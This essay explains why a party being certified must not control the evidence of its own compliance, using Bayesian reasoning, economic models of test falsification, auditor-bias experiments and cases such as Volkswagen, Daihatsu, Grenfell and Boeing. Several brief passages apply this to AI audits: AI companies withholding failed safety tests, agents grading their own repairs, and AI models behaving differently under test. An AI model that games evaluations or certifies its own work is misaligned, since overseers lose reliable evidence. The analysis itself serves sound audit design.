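# Keeping the evidence out of the hands of the party being certified, and what hardware can add

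## What does the principle say, and what counts as controlling the evidence?

A factory measures the smoke from its own chimney and sends the readings to the environmental regulator. Nobody outside the factory watches the instruments. If the readings are below the legal limit, the regulator treats the factory as compliant.

Arrangements of this kind are a type of conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard for the field, defines as showing that something meets stated requirements. The thing assessed can be a product, process, person, organisation or claim. Testing, inspection, auditing and certification are all forms of conformity assessment. Under the standard's definition, an audit obtains relevant information about the thing under review and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. ISO's *Conformity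 assessment*, a plain-language web page, describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements.

The vocabulary also sorts assessments by who carries them out. A first-party assessment is done by the person or organization that provides the thing being assessed, or that is itself being assessed. Providers include makers, designers and owners, and even investors and advertisers. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the thing, such as a purchaser, a consumer group or a regulator that protects the public. The factory's regulator is therefore probably a second party, although most people would call it a third. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. The label depends on who controls the assessment, not on who employs the assessor. If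 a company hires an outside consultant to run its internal audit and directs the work, ISO/IEC still classes the audit as first-party.

Ordinary usage is looser. "Self-certification" is the usual name for the American system of car safety. Deka and Sarkar (2026) explain in *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* that a US manufacturer itself certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards and fixes a label to it, with no government approval before sale. The technical term for this is a supplier's declaration of conformity. Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, calls it by far the most common practice for products entering the world market. However, IAF's *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), from the former international association of accreditation bodies, objects to companies that "certify"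 their own management systems, because a certificate has to come from an independent, accredited body.

All these arrangements have the same three roles, whatever they are called. The certified party is the firm, product or system whose compliance is in question. Evidence from it, such as readings, test reports, logs or samples, goes to a certifier, which judges the evidence and issues a certificate, an approval or an audit opinion. The certifier may be a certification body, an accounting firm or, in the factory's case, a government office. The relying party acts on the certificate, usually without seeing the evidence behind it. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) illustrate the need for certification with a car buyer, who cannot simply take the dealer's word that the car is safe. They argue that certification grew up in fields such as finance, healthcare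 and food safety because buyers could not check reliability for themselves. The drawback is that if the factory's reading is false, even an honest regulator can end up assuring the people living downwind that the air is clean.

### The judge and the evidence

The principle is that the certified party must not control the evidence of its own compliance. Control means the power to fabricate, alter, select or stage that evidence, or to choose its judge or its test, without being detected. A party can have this power and never use it. For example, a factory that has reported every figure faithfully still controls its evidence if it could have changed any figure undetected, and the regulator cannot distinguish it from a factory that did change its figures.

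People in other trades have arrived at much the same rule. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a proposal for checking software that AI agents write, lists "no self-certification" as its first principle, under which nothing the builder produces, including its own tests, ever counts as evidence on its own. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, writes that accountability collapses into "a polished form of self-attestation" when an AI agent repairs a program, writes the tests for the repair, summarises the results and declares them sufficient.

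People tend to confuse the demand that the judge be independent of the certified party with the demand that the evidence be independent of it. ISO/IEC defines independence as the freedom of a person or organisation from the control or authority of another person or organisation, so the definition does not cover a set of readings. The labels of first, second and third party apply to each activity separately, so the definitions do not rule out a third-party certificate based on first-party measurements.

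Either demand can be met without the other. If an incorruptible regulator works only from figures that the factory typed into a form, the judge is independent but the evidence is not. If a sealed meter sends its readings straight to a public archive, but the factory's own environmental manager decides whether they pass, only the evidence is independent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, build this separation into a grading scheme for audits of AI agents. One scale, from 0 to 3, grades who controls the auditor, from self-review up to an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. A second grades whether the audited party, or a company hosting or supplying its system, could have altered the evidence undetected. A third is for auditors that are themselves AI systems and share components with the system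 they check. The audit's overall grade is its lowest score. In one example, a regulator appoints the auditor, which earns a 3 for control of the auditor, but the auditor uses the audited party's own AI model and reads self-reported logs. The audit gets 0, and the logs alone would have been enough for that grade. In another, an internal team in the same reporting line as the people it audits uses evidence that nobody in the company could have forged, and the audit gets 1.

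Taking the lowest score is sound as far as it goes, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only a captured auditor, who will sign any opinion, or doctored evidence, which will support any story. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a 2 on one scale need not represent the same strength as a 2 on another, so the grades are better for identifying a weak point than for ranking audits finely.

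The two failures also differ in whether anyone can repair them. If a compliant manager approves failing readings from a sealed meter, the readings survive, and a stricter judge who obtains them can reach the right answer later. A stricter judge doesn't help if the readings were false from the start, because there is no better evidence to use.

### Five ways of controlling evidence

A certified party can control the evidence in five ways.

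- Fabricating is inventing a result. Takata, the airbag maker, supplied carmakers with false test reports that hid ruptures during testing.
- Altering is changing a genuine record. Kobe Steel rewrote data on inspection certificates for aluminium and copper, which affected about 500 customers.
- Selecting is passing on true results and holding others back. An AI company might publish the safety tests its model passed and say nothing of the rest.
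- Staging is behaving differently, or presenting a different product, during the test. At General Motors in India, employees set specially tuned, cleaner engines aside for emissions inspections.
- Choosing the judge or the test is deciding who will look, or what they will look for. A company might approach several auditors and hire the most lenient.

The Takata, Kobe Steel and General Motors cases come from Deka and Sarkar, who used court outcomes and company admissions to compile thirteen failures of compliance documents in the car industry. The examples of selecting and of choosing a judge are hypothetical, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) treat both as real concerns in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They note that public information about AI systems rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They also want standard terms of engagement to stop companies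 from shopping for favourable auditors, and auditors who set their own measures and criteria instead of validating an approach the company picked in advance.

Deka and Sarkar group fabricating and altering together, since both leave a false document behind, but they are worth separating because they call for different protections. Suppose the factory must file each day's readings with an outside witness by midnight. If it then changed Tuesday's figure on Friday, the change would be detectable, but it could still invent Tuesday's figure on Tuesday. Ghanem and Al-Bander make this distinction in their evidence scale. Records whose fingerprints an outside party has witnessed resist later rewriting, but only records that originate in protected hardware also resist invention by the company that runs the system.

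Selecting evidence requires no false records, because a record that is genuine and complete in itself can still mislead anyone who takes it for the whole. This can happen by accident. Ghanem and Al-Bander report a case from a company that checks web pages, where the instrument stopped reading at a fixed size of about eight megabytes and 74 of the responses it collected were exactly that long. A digest (a short fingerprint computed from a file) of such a response is correct, and no one has tampered with it, but it covers only the beginning of the page. They propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the observer left out and why. Without such a statement, nobody should use the record to draw conclusions beyond the part it covers. For the factory, that would mean reporting the hours when the meter was off as well as those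 when it was on.

Staging is even harder to detect, because every document can be true, and securing the records does not help if the test itself is staged. The best-known instance is Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that ran the full emissions controls only under official test conditions. As Deka and Sarkar point out, the test data were real measurements, and the paperwork was complete and consistent. Cross-checking documents could not have exposed the deception; somebody had to measure the cars outside the test. The Indian case was cruder, with honest measurements of engines that did not represent the ones on sale.

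The party being certified can also control the judge or the test before any evidence exists, often in milder ways than auditor-shopping. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers who grant outsiders access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment, which they could do without altering any individual finding. Knowing the test in advance also helps the party being certified. *Who Verifies the Builder?* therefore has the verifier withhold its checks and give the builder only reproducible examples of failure, since a builder that saw the checks would learn to satisfy them instead of the requirements.

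### Beyond the old maxim

Lawyers have a much older rule, *nemo iudex in causa sua*, which means that no one should be judge in their own cause. A Roman imperial decree of 376 forbade people to decide their own cases. The English judge Edward Coke made the idea a maxim of the common law in the seventeenth century, and in Dr Bonham's Case of 1610 he held that the College of Physicians could not judge a dispute to which it was a party.

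The maxim applies to the judge. It does not stop litigants from giving evidence, and it has little need to in court, because an opponent has every reason to contradict them and can call other witnesses. Certification usually has no such opponent. The certifier hears only from the party that wants the certificate, and that party also supplies most of the evidence. If the principle covered only the judge, the factory's regulator could be impartial and still depend on the factory's figures, so the principle applies to the witness as well.

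### What the certified party may still do

The principle allows the certified party to supply access, documents and even the measuring equipment, provided it cannot undetectably change what they show. Keeping that party away from the evidence altogether would be impossible in most fields. An auditor of an AI company, for example, needs to see training processes, governance records and the inside of the model, and to interview staff, and only the company can grant that access. Similarly, a factory may own the meter, house it and pay for its electricity. It may even be able to break the meter open, as long as the damage would be obvious to the next inspector. But a company is selecting evidence, not just supplying access, once it decides which records the auditor may see and nobody can tell what is missing.

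One example is the European standard for inspection certificates in the metals trade. For a type 3.1 certificate, the manufacturer's own inspector, who must be independent of the production department, validates the test results. Type 3.2 also requires the purchaser's representative or an outside body to witness the tests and countersign. The manufacturer still produces the metal and may still run the tests, but it is no longer the only party that sees them. According to Deka and Sarkar, the certificates that Kobe Steel rewrote followed the 3.1 pattern, with validation done entirely within the company.

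Dykstra takes a similar position on software. An AI system may help to produce and organise evidence about its own work, so long as others can inspect that evidence independently of the system. He asks for meaningful rather than perfect separation, and for more of it as the stakes rise. A set of tests qualifies if it existed before the repair and the agent cannot write or modify it. He does not count a second AI model with the same prompts, tools, data and organisational incentives, because he thinks it adds redundancy without real independence.

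### Two meanings of "attestation"

The word "attestation" causes confusion here because its meaning in standards differs from its everyday regulatory use. In standards, it means issuing a statement that something has met the requirements, whoever issues it. Merkel explains that when the first party issues the statement it is a supplier's declaration, and when a third party does so it is certification. In everyday regulatory use, the word has come to refer more to the supplier's own statement. Until recently, every US federal agency had to collect a "self-attestation", in which software producers vouched for themselves on a common form, before using certain of their products. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) reports that the White House budget office ended this government-wide requirement on 23 January 2026 and left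 each agency to set its own.

Computer engineers use "attestation" to mean nearly the opposite. In remote attestation, a hardware component signs a statement about the software on a machine, using a key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to misuse, and someone elsewhere checks the statement. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, gives the example of a bank's computer that will not deal with another system unless that system is known to be in a good state. The roles match the certification chain almost one for one. An "Attester" produces "Evidence" about itself, a "Verifier" appraises it, and a "Relying Party" decides whether to trust the machine. The machine does report on itself, as a company does when it gives its own word, but the hardware is meant to keep the owner from dictating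 the report.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use both meanings, at opposite ends of the evidence scale. They use "self-attestation" for an agent's monthly report on its own controls, which scores 0, and "attested" for records from protected hardware, which score 3.

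## Why is evidence worth so little when the certified party controls it?

Ghanem and Al-Bander's score of 0 for an agent's report on its own controls may seem harsh, since many such reports are presumably true. But a relying party has to decide how much weight to give a report without knowing whether it is true, and that depends on how often a non-compliant party would have produced the same report. The argument against letting the certified party control the evidence has four premises:

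1. Evidence is informative only so far as compliant and non-compliant parties would produce it at different rates.
2. A party that controls the evidence can produce the favourable kind whether or not it complies.
3. Some non-compliant parties have a reason to do so, because a certificate brings customers or permission to operate.
4. Relying parties cannot tell which parties those are.

If all four hold, a favourable result should barely change anyone's mind.

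### A hundred firms

Statisticians capture the difference in rates with the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which compliant firms produce a result divided by the rate at which non-compliant firms produce it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then gives:

odds of compliance after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Evidence changes the odds only through the likelihood ratio, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. Such a signal has a ratio of 1 and leaves people's beliefs unchanged.

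Suppose 80 of 100 firms comply, so the odds that any one firm complies are 4 to 1. Even a good test sometimes fails a good product, so compliant firms pass 95% of the time, and 76 of the 80 pass. How strongly a pass indicates compliance then depends only on how many of the other 20 firms also pass.

| Pass rate of non-compliant firms | Non-compliant firms that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass |
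|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 9.5 | 97% |
| 50% | 10 | 1.9 | 88% |
| 90% | 18 | 1.06 | 81% |
| 100% | 20 | 0.95 | 79% |

Suppose 80 of 100 firms are compliant, and 76 of those pass. If non-compliant firms pass only 10% of the time, 2 of the 20 also pass, and a pass raises a customer's confidence that a firm is compliant from 80% to about 97%. If they pass 90% of the time, the certifier issues 94 certificates, and a pass raises the customer's confidence by about one percentage point. If every non-compliant firm fakes its pass, a pass slightly lowers the customer's confidence, because the only firms that fail are compliant ones that honestly reported an unlucky result.

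A firm that can fake one report can usually fake the next, so its second report adds little to its first. Two tests that each had a likelihood ratio of 9.5 would raise the odds from 4:1 to 361:1 only if their errors were unrelated.

### If most firms are honest

If the objection that most firms don't cheat means that most firms comply, a certificate still adds little. Suppose 95 of the 100 comply. A customer who knows this starts out 95% confident in a firm, and a pass that non-compliant firms obtain 90% of the time raises that to just over 95%. The likelihood ratio is still 1.06. The customer is right to be confident, but that confidence comes almost entirely from knowing the industry.

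The reply could also mean that most non-compliant firms would admit a bad result, which would improve the evidence. Suppose that fakers always pass and that other non-compliant firms pass 10% of the time. After seeing a pass, the customer can be 87% confident that the firm is compliant if ten of the 20 non-compliant firms fake, and 95% confident if only two do. But to use these figures, the customer would have to know how many firms fake, and a successful fake looks exactly like a real pass.

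This also hurts honest firms, because their genuine passes earn no more trust than fake ones. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) describes the general problem, which economists call the "lemons problem" after a slang term for bad used cars. If buyers can't learn about quality, everything sells at the same price, and sellers whose goods are poor have good reason not to disclose it.

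### If faking is expensive

A party that can produce favourable evidence whether or not it complies may still have reasons not to fake it. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) mentions expected fines, damage to reputation, the price of the technology and the psychological burden of lying. If these deterrents are strong enough, fewer non-compliant firms will fake a pass, and a pass will again be useful evidence of compliance.

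Perez-Richet and Skreta work out how much is enough, with car emissions as their leading example. Each car's true score is the legal limit minus its real emissions, so a car complies if its score is zero or more. The manufacturer wants approval whatever the score. It can secretly make the car appear cleaner during the test, at a cost that rises with the exaggeration. The regulator designs the test knowing this, and wants to approve the compliant cars and no others.

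When faking has no downside, no test the regulator could design would be informative. The regulator does what it would have done without a test, approving every car if the average car is good enough and otherwise rejecting them all, including the clean ones.

When faking does cost something, the best test has the regulator set the pass mark above the true requirement and expect compliant manufacturers to exaggerate their scores to reach it. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification". In one of their numerical examples, scores are spread evenly from −3 to 2, and approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer. Exaggerating by *d* points costs γ × *d*/(1 + *d*), where γ (gamma) sets the general level of costs.

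With γ at 2, the regulator sets the pass mark at 1. A car with a true score of exactly 0 needs one extra point, which costs 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as the value of approval. Raising a compliant car's score to the mark therefore never costs more than approval is worth, while raising a non-compliant car's score always does. The regulator approves all the compliant cars and no others, although many of the test results are false.

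With γ at 1.3, even the highest possible pass mark would not deter all faking. If a car just misses the requirement, its maker could fake a top score at a cost of about 0.87, while approval is worth 1. The regulator does best to approve such cars about 13% of the time without a faked score, so that faking would gain the maker no more than it cost. The regulator approves worse cars less often and never approves the worst.

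With γ at 1, faking always costs less than approval is worth. The regulator must turn away one compliant car in five, because if it approved every car with a top score, makers of very dirty cars would find it worthwhile to fake one. By the paper's formulas, approval is still good evidence of compliance, since only about 4% of non-compliant cars get it. But as faking gets cheaper, the regulator must approve fewer cars to keep approval meaningful. With γ at 0.1, it would approve only 8% of compliant cars.

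So even moderate faking costs can help a lot in theory. But the regulator in the model knows how much faking costs and can commit in advance to randomly rejecting some clean cars and approving some dirty ones, which would be hard to defend in public. In practice, the cost also differs from firm to firm. *Score-based mechanisms (2024)*, a model of evidence such as transcripts and disability certificates, allows for such differences by letting people vary in their gaming ability and discomfort about lying. Perez-Richet and Skreta note that, in related work, information about gaming ability tends to crowd out information about quality when outsiders cannot observe that ability. A high score may then mean either that the product is good or that the firm is good at tests.

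*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models someone who keeps a candidate on probation and tests it until ready to accept or reject it. One of its motivating examples is a regulator that chooses how often to audit a firm. A bad candidate can pay to imitate a good one. It gains more by imitating when the test is more decisive, and once it imitates, the test no longer separates good from bad. This limits how informative any test can be. Where imitation is cheap and probation is costly, the tester does best to skip testing and decide at once on its prior beliefs. By the same logic, a certificate becomes less reliable as it becomes more valuable to its holder, unless faking it also becomes more expensive.

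Detecting falsification is another way to raise its cost. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that a regulator that can see how far a manufacturer has falsified its inputs can mark down the result accordingly, and the prospect of a markdown discourages falsification. Detection improves the test most when falsification costs little, and when it costs nothing, the test yields no useful information without detection.

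### If silence counts as guilt

Relying parties could perhaps protect themselves by distrusting any firm that publishes no results. If firms with good results always publish them, a silent firm must have something to hide. Economists call the process that follows "unravelling".

In Grossman's example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box, from zero to 100, and can be vague about the number but cannot lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so, because buyers will pay more. If another seller says "at least 99", buyers can conclude that the box holds exactly 99, since a seller with 100 would have said 100. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on down to zero, so buyers treat a seller who says nothing as having an empty box. Buyers always assume the worst that is consistent with the seller's statement, so the seller does best to disclose everything. Milgrom independently reached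 the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one.

Both economists explicitly assume that sellers cannot lie. Grossman considers only truthful statements that anyone can check afterwards at no cost. The buyer of a diamond, for example, can return it if "an objective party" finds that it weighs less than the seller promised. Milgrom's salesman may hide data but "cannot misreport them", perhaps because a demonstration would expose a lie or because the law forbids one. Without that assumption, the result does not hold. Every seller, even one with an empty box, would write "100 apples" on the box, and the labels would be worthless however suspicious the buyers were.

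Suspicion can therefore protect outsiders from a party that selects its evidence, but not from one that fabricates, alters or stages it. Even against selection, it works only if outsiders can see that something is missing, as Milgrom also assumes. A regulator that expects an hourly reading from a factory chimney can count each missing hour as a violation. But people who read an AI company's published safety results usually don't know how many tests the company ran, so they can't count the unpublished ones as failures.

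Grossman offers a way around the checking problem. When quality is too hard to describe or verify, the seller can give a full warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down, and buyers can treat a refusal as a bad sign. This works because the breakdown happens after the sale, when the seller no longer controls the evidence.

### Bias without deceit

The pass rate of non-compliant firms can rise even if nobody decides to cheat. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argue in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* that the real problem in auditing is unconscious bias rather than fraud. Much of bookkeeping is subjective, and accounting firms are close to their clients, so even an honest and meticulous auditor can distort the figures without meaning to.

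*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this in three experiments. The first recruited 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five short, difficult cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle, and decided whether the company's proposed treatment was acceptable. Half the auditors were told that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's treatment 29% of the time and the second 21%, a statistically significant difference. When the auditors gave their own figures for the correct accounting, the first group's were also more favourable to the company, but not significantly so.

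An eight-point difference is modest, but several features of the study probably reduced it. The cases were hypothetical, nobody had to justify an answer to a client, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had also just moved from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, which may have made them unusually wary.

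The second experiment tested whether people could set the bias aside if they had a reason to. Its 112 participants, mostly young adults recruited around two universities, worked in groups of four as the buyer of a company, the seller, and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information about the company. After giving advice, each adviser wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were instructed to be as impartial as they could, and they earned a bonus if their valuation came within $3 million of the figure set by a panel of professors. The panel valued the company at $14 million, while the sellers' advisers put it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

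The advisers knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Those on the seller's side thought it had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and those on the buyer's side thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates explain only about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. How the advisers were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Even those on a flat fee favoured their own side, though they gained nothing by it. In the third experiment every adviser received a flat fee, and the two sides were still about $5 million apart. More than half of those advisers bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only a quarter were right.

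These experiments concern people who judge evidence, but producing it involves similar judgements. A factory's engineers decide which hours are typical, when an instrument needs recalibrating and whether a strange reading is an error. An engineer who double-checks every high reading and accepts every low one will send the regulator figures that are too low, and may believe they are accurate. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing.

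Fraud can also be common. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of ordinary pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat falsely reported readings below the legal limit. A relying party doesn't need to know how much of the problem is fraud and how much is bias, because either one brings the pass rates of good and bad firms closer together.

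### Evidence that is costly to fake

Faking the evidence should therefore cost a non-compliant party more than the certificate is worth to it, while producing honest evidence should stay cheap for a compliant one. One way to arrange this is to have someone independent take the readings. To change a figure, the factory would then have to bribe or deceive that person, who might refuse or report it. Fines and random checks can also raise the cost of faking, even if the factory still takes the readings itself.

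Unconscious bias is a reason to keep evidence out of the certified party's hands where that is affordable. A fine cannot easily deter people from something they don't know they are doing, and the bonus for accuracy did not remove the advisers' bias in the experiment. An instrument that automatically records every hour takes away the engineer's choice of which readings to keep, whether dishonest or merely hopeful. But separation isn't always worth the price, because faking only has to be expensive relative to the gain. A signed form may be good enough when a certificate is worth a few hundred dollars to the firm, but far too weak when a contract worth millions depends on the certificate.

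## What went wrong in industries where firms tested or vouched for themselves?

Official investigators have reconstructed how firms used their control of the evidence in several industries where a certificate was worth far more than it cost to produce a false result. Four of the five cases concern products that hundreds of thousands of people drove, flew in or lived behind. The fifth concerns computer security, where reform was still unsettled in late 2026.

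### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A carmaker cannot legally sell a car in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the certificate depends mostly on the carmaker's own tests. Manufacturers certify to the EPA that their products will meet the federal emission standards, and the EPA then issues the certificate, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The tests take place indoors, with the car on rollers and the driver following a published schedule of speeds. The EPA repeats some of them in its own laboratory.

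Anyone who knows the test schedule can write software that recognises the test. Volkswagen's software ran the full emissions controls only when it detected a test, using inputs such as speed, running time, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma, at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the US Congress's research service, gives the range as 10 to 40 times. About 482,000 cars in the United States from model years 2009 to 2015 had the software, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*, and Volkswagen later put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

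This was staging, and it defeated the EPA's repeat tests as easily as it defeated the originals. The agency owned the laboratory and the instruments, but Volkswagen knew in advance what the test would look like. (AI models that behave differently under test pose a similar problem.)

Researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the gap between laboratory and road emissions by driving three diesel cars in ordinary traffic with portable instruments on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed when the researchers tested them on rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that the excess appeared in older and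 newer Volkswagens, which used different technologies to clean the exhaust. That made a fault in one component a less likely explanation.

The road measurements, published in 2014, showed that the cars were dirty, but only Volkswagen knew why, and it did not admit to the software until September 2015. In the meantime, it blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference when California's regulator retested them. It confessed only after the regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

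A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all car manufacturers that it would add tests designed to look for defeat devices, the legal term for such software, in a letter reproduced in The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). An EPA official told reporters that manufacturers would not know in advance what the new tests were. The European Union began requiring on-road tests for new types of car in September 2017. Both changes make staging harder, because software on an unfamiliar road can't easily tell a test from ordinary driving.

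### Daihatsu's crash tests

Daihatsu, a Japanese maker of small cars that belongs to Toyota, submitted many of its own safety test results to Japan's transport ministry to get models approved. In April 2023, after a whistleblower's report, it admitted that it had rigged side-collision tests by altering the door linings of the test cars so that those cars would do better than the ones on sale. In May it disclosed that it had also submitted data from one side of a car for the other in a side-collision test that required results for both.

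The company then commissioned an independent committee, whose report appeared that December. According to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), the committee found 174 new irregularities in 25 test categories, affecting 64 models and three engines. Daihatsu halted all shipments the same day. ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments* reports that the oldest case dated from 1989 and that misconduct was particularly common after 2014.

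Most of the 174 instances the committee counted at Daihatsu required little ingenuity. In 143 of them, someone had written something false in a report, such as details of a headrest impact test or the speed at which a test took place. In 28, staff had improperly modified or adjusted the test vehicle. In some crash tests, for example, they set off the airbag with a timer, when in a car on the road a sensor has to detect the collision. Only three instances involved tampering with the original data, presumably because few people outside the company ever asked to see it.

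The committee blamed development schedules so tight that they left no time to repeat a failed crash test. Its chair, Makoto Kaiami, said the committee did not hold Toyota responsible and that Daihatsu had been trying to meet expectations it had set for itself. Volkswagen cheated because its cars could not pass, but Daihatsu's engineers often seem to have expected theirs to pass and skipped the work needed to show it. When the company and the ministry retested the cars, nearly all met the safety standards.

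That is some comfort to the owners, but it doesn't rescue the certificates, which would have looked the same for unsafe models.

The ministry withdrew its approval of three small trucks in January 2024 and let other models return to sale only after it had checked them. It also told other manufacturers to search their records for similar problems. By June, five more companies, including Toyota itself, had reported irregularities. All five had held evidence of their misconduct for years but reported it only when the ministry asked.

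### Fire tests on the materials used at Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. A refurbishment had covered the building in combustible cladding panels and insulation. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that manufacturers had used "deliberate and sustained strategies" to manipulate tests and mislead the market, according to The Independent's *Grenfell Tower fire that killed 72 was result of decades of institutional*.

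Outside laboratories ran the decisive tests with their own staff and instruments, but the manufacturers paid for the tests, chose what to put in them, and decided who would see the results.

Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, wanted to sell it for buildings over 18 metres high. One way to show that a wall was safe enough was to have a laboratory build a complete section of outside wall several storeys high, light a fire at the bottom and measure how far the heat spread. The first wall containing Celotex's insulation failed in early 2014. For the second test, in May, Celotex added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical points, close to the instruments used to judge the result, and the wall passed. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, had been complicit. The laboratory's test report left the boards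 out of its description of the wall, so readers would have thought that a much simpler wall had passed. Celotex then advertised the insulation as acceptable for buildings above 18 metres.

Kingspan, a competitor whose insulation was also on the tower in small amounts, relied on a genuine pass from 2005. That test covered one complete wall, so the pass was weak evidence about walls with other materials in them. Kingspan still marketed the insulation for tall buildings in general, and kept citing the test after changing the product in 2006. Later tests on walls containing the new version went disastrously. The inquiry found that Kingspan had "knowingly created a false market in insulation", as quoted by The London Economic.

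Arconic made the cladding panels used in the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower. They had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Builders could rivet the panels flat to the wall or fold them into boxes called cassettes, as they did at Grenfell. In French laboratory tests, the riveted version got a fairly good rating, but the cassettes burned so badly that the laboratory stopped the test. Arconic had both results by early 2005 but did not give the bad one to the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products in the UK. The Board's 2008 certificate did not distinguish the two versions. According to Global Insulation, the inquiry called the cassette panels "extremely dangerous" and by far the largest contributor to the fire. Arconic has denied misleading any certification body, customer or member of the public.

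Celotex staged its test, while Kingspan and Arconic mostly promoted good results and kept quiet about bad ones. An independent laboratory can stop the manufacturer from tampering with a reading without preventing either problem, because its report describes only the wall the manufacturer brought in. According to the inquiry, one laboratory did not describe even that honestly. The inquiry also criticised the certifiers, including the Board, whose incompetence had helped the manufacturers' strategies succeed.

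In 2018, England banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres, which removed the need to rely on such tests for those buildings. The inquiry addressed the evidence more directly. It recommended that a new construction regulator issue the certificates, that every certificate include all the test results behind it, and that manufacturers be required to give the regulator a product's full testing history. To satisfy that last requirement, Arconic would have had to hand over the cassette result or tell a lie that the French laboratory's records would have exposed.

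### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to bring it up. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on the reading of a single sensor and had left it out of the pilots' manual.

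The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, had not examined every part of the design itself. It delegates some certification work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress mandated. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives check on the FAA's behalf whether designs meet the rules, while remaining on Boeing's payroll. The agency might also learn about problems through them. The House Transportation Committee (2020) identified "inherent conflicts of interest" in the arrangement. This is an unusually complete case of a company choosing its own judge, because Boeing's own staff made the findings on delegated matters.

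The more damaging failure was that safety information inside Boeing did not reach the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the outcome as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of the committee's findings. Boeing did not report the result to the FAA. In 2016, one authorized representative raised concerns within Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly but did not relay them to the agency, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

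That same year, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, increasing the maximum distance it could move the tail's horizontal stabilizer at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training did not. The FAA's internal communication was partly to blame. But Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents describing the change, so those engineers were assessing a weaker system than the one in the aircraft.

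The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote its final report, so its wording should be treated with care, but there is little reason to doubt the sequence of events. An international panel of aviation regulators had already concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The final report also criticised decisions the FAA had kept for itself. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

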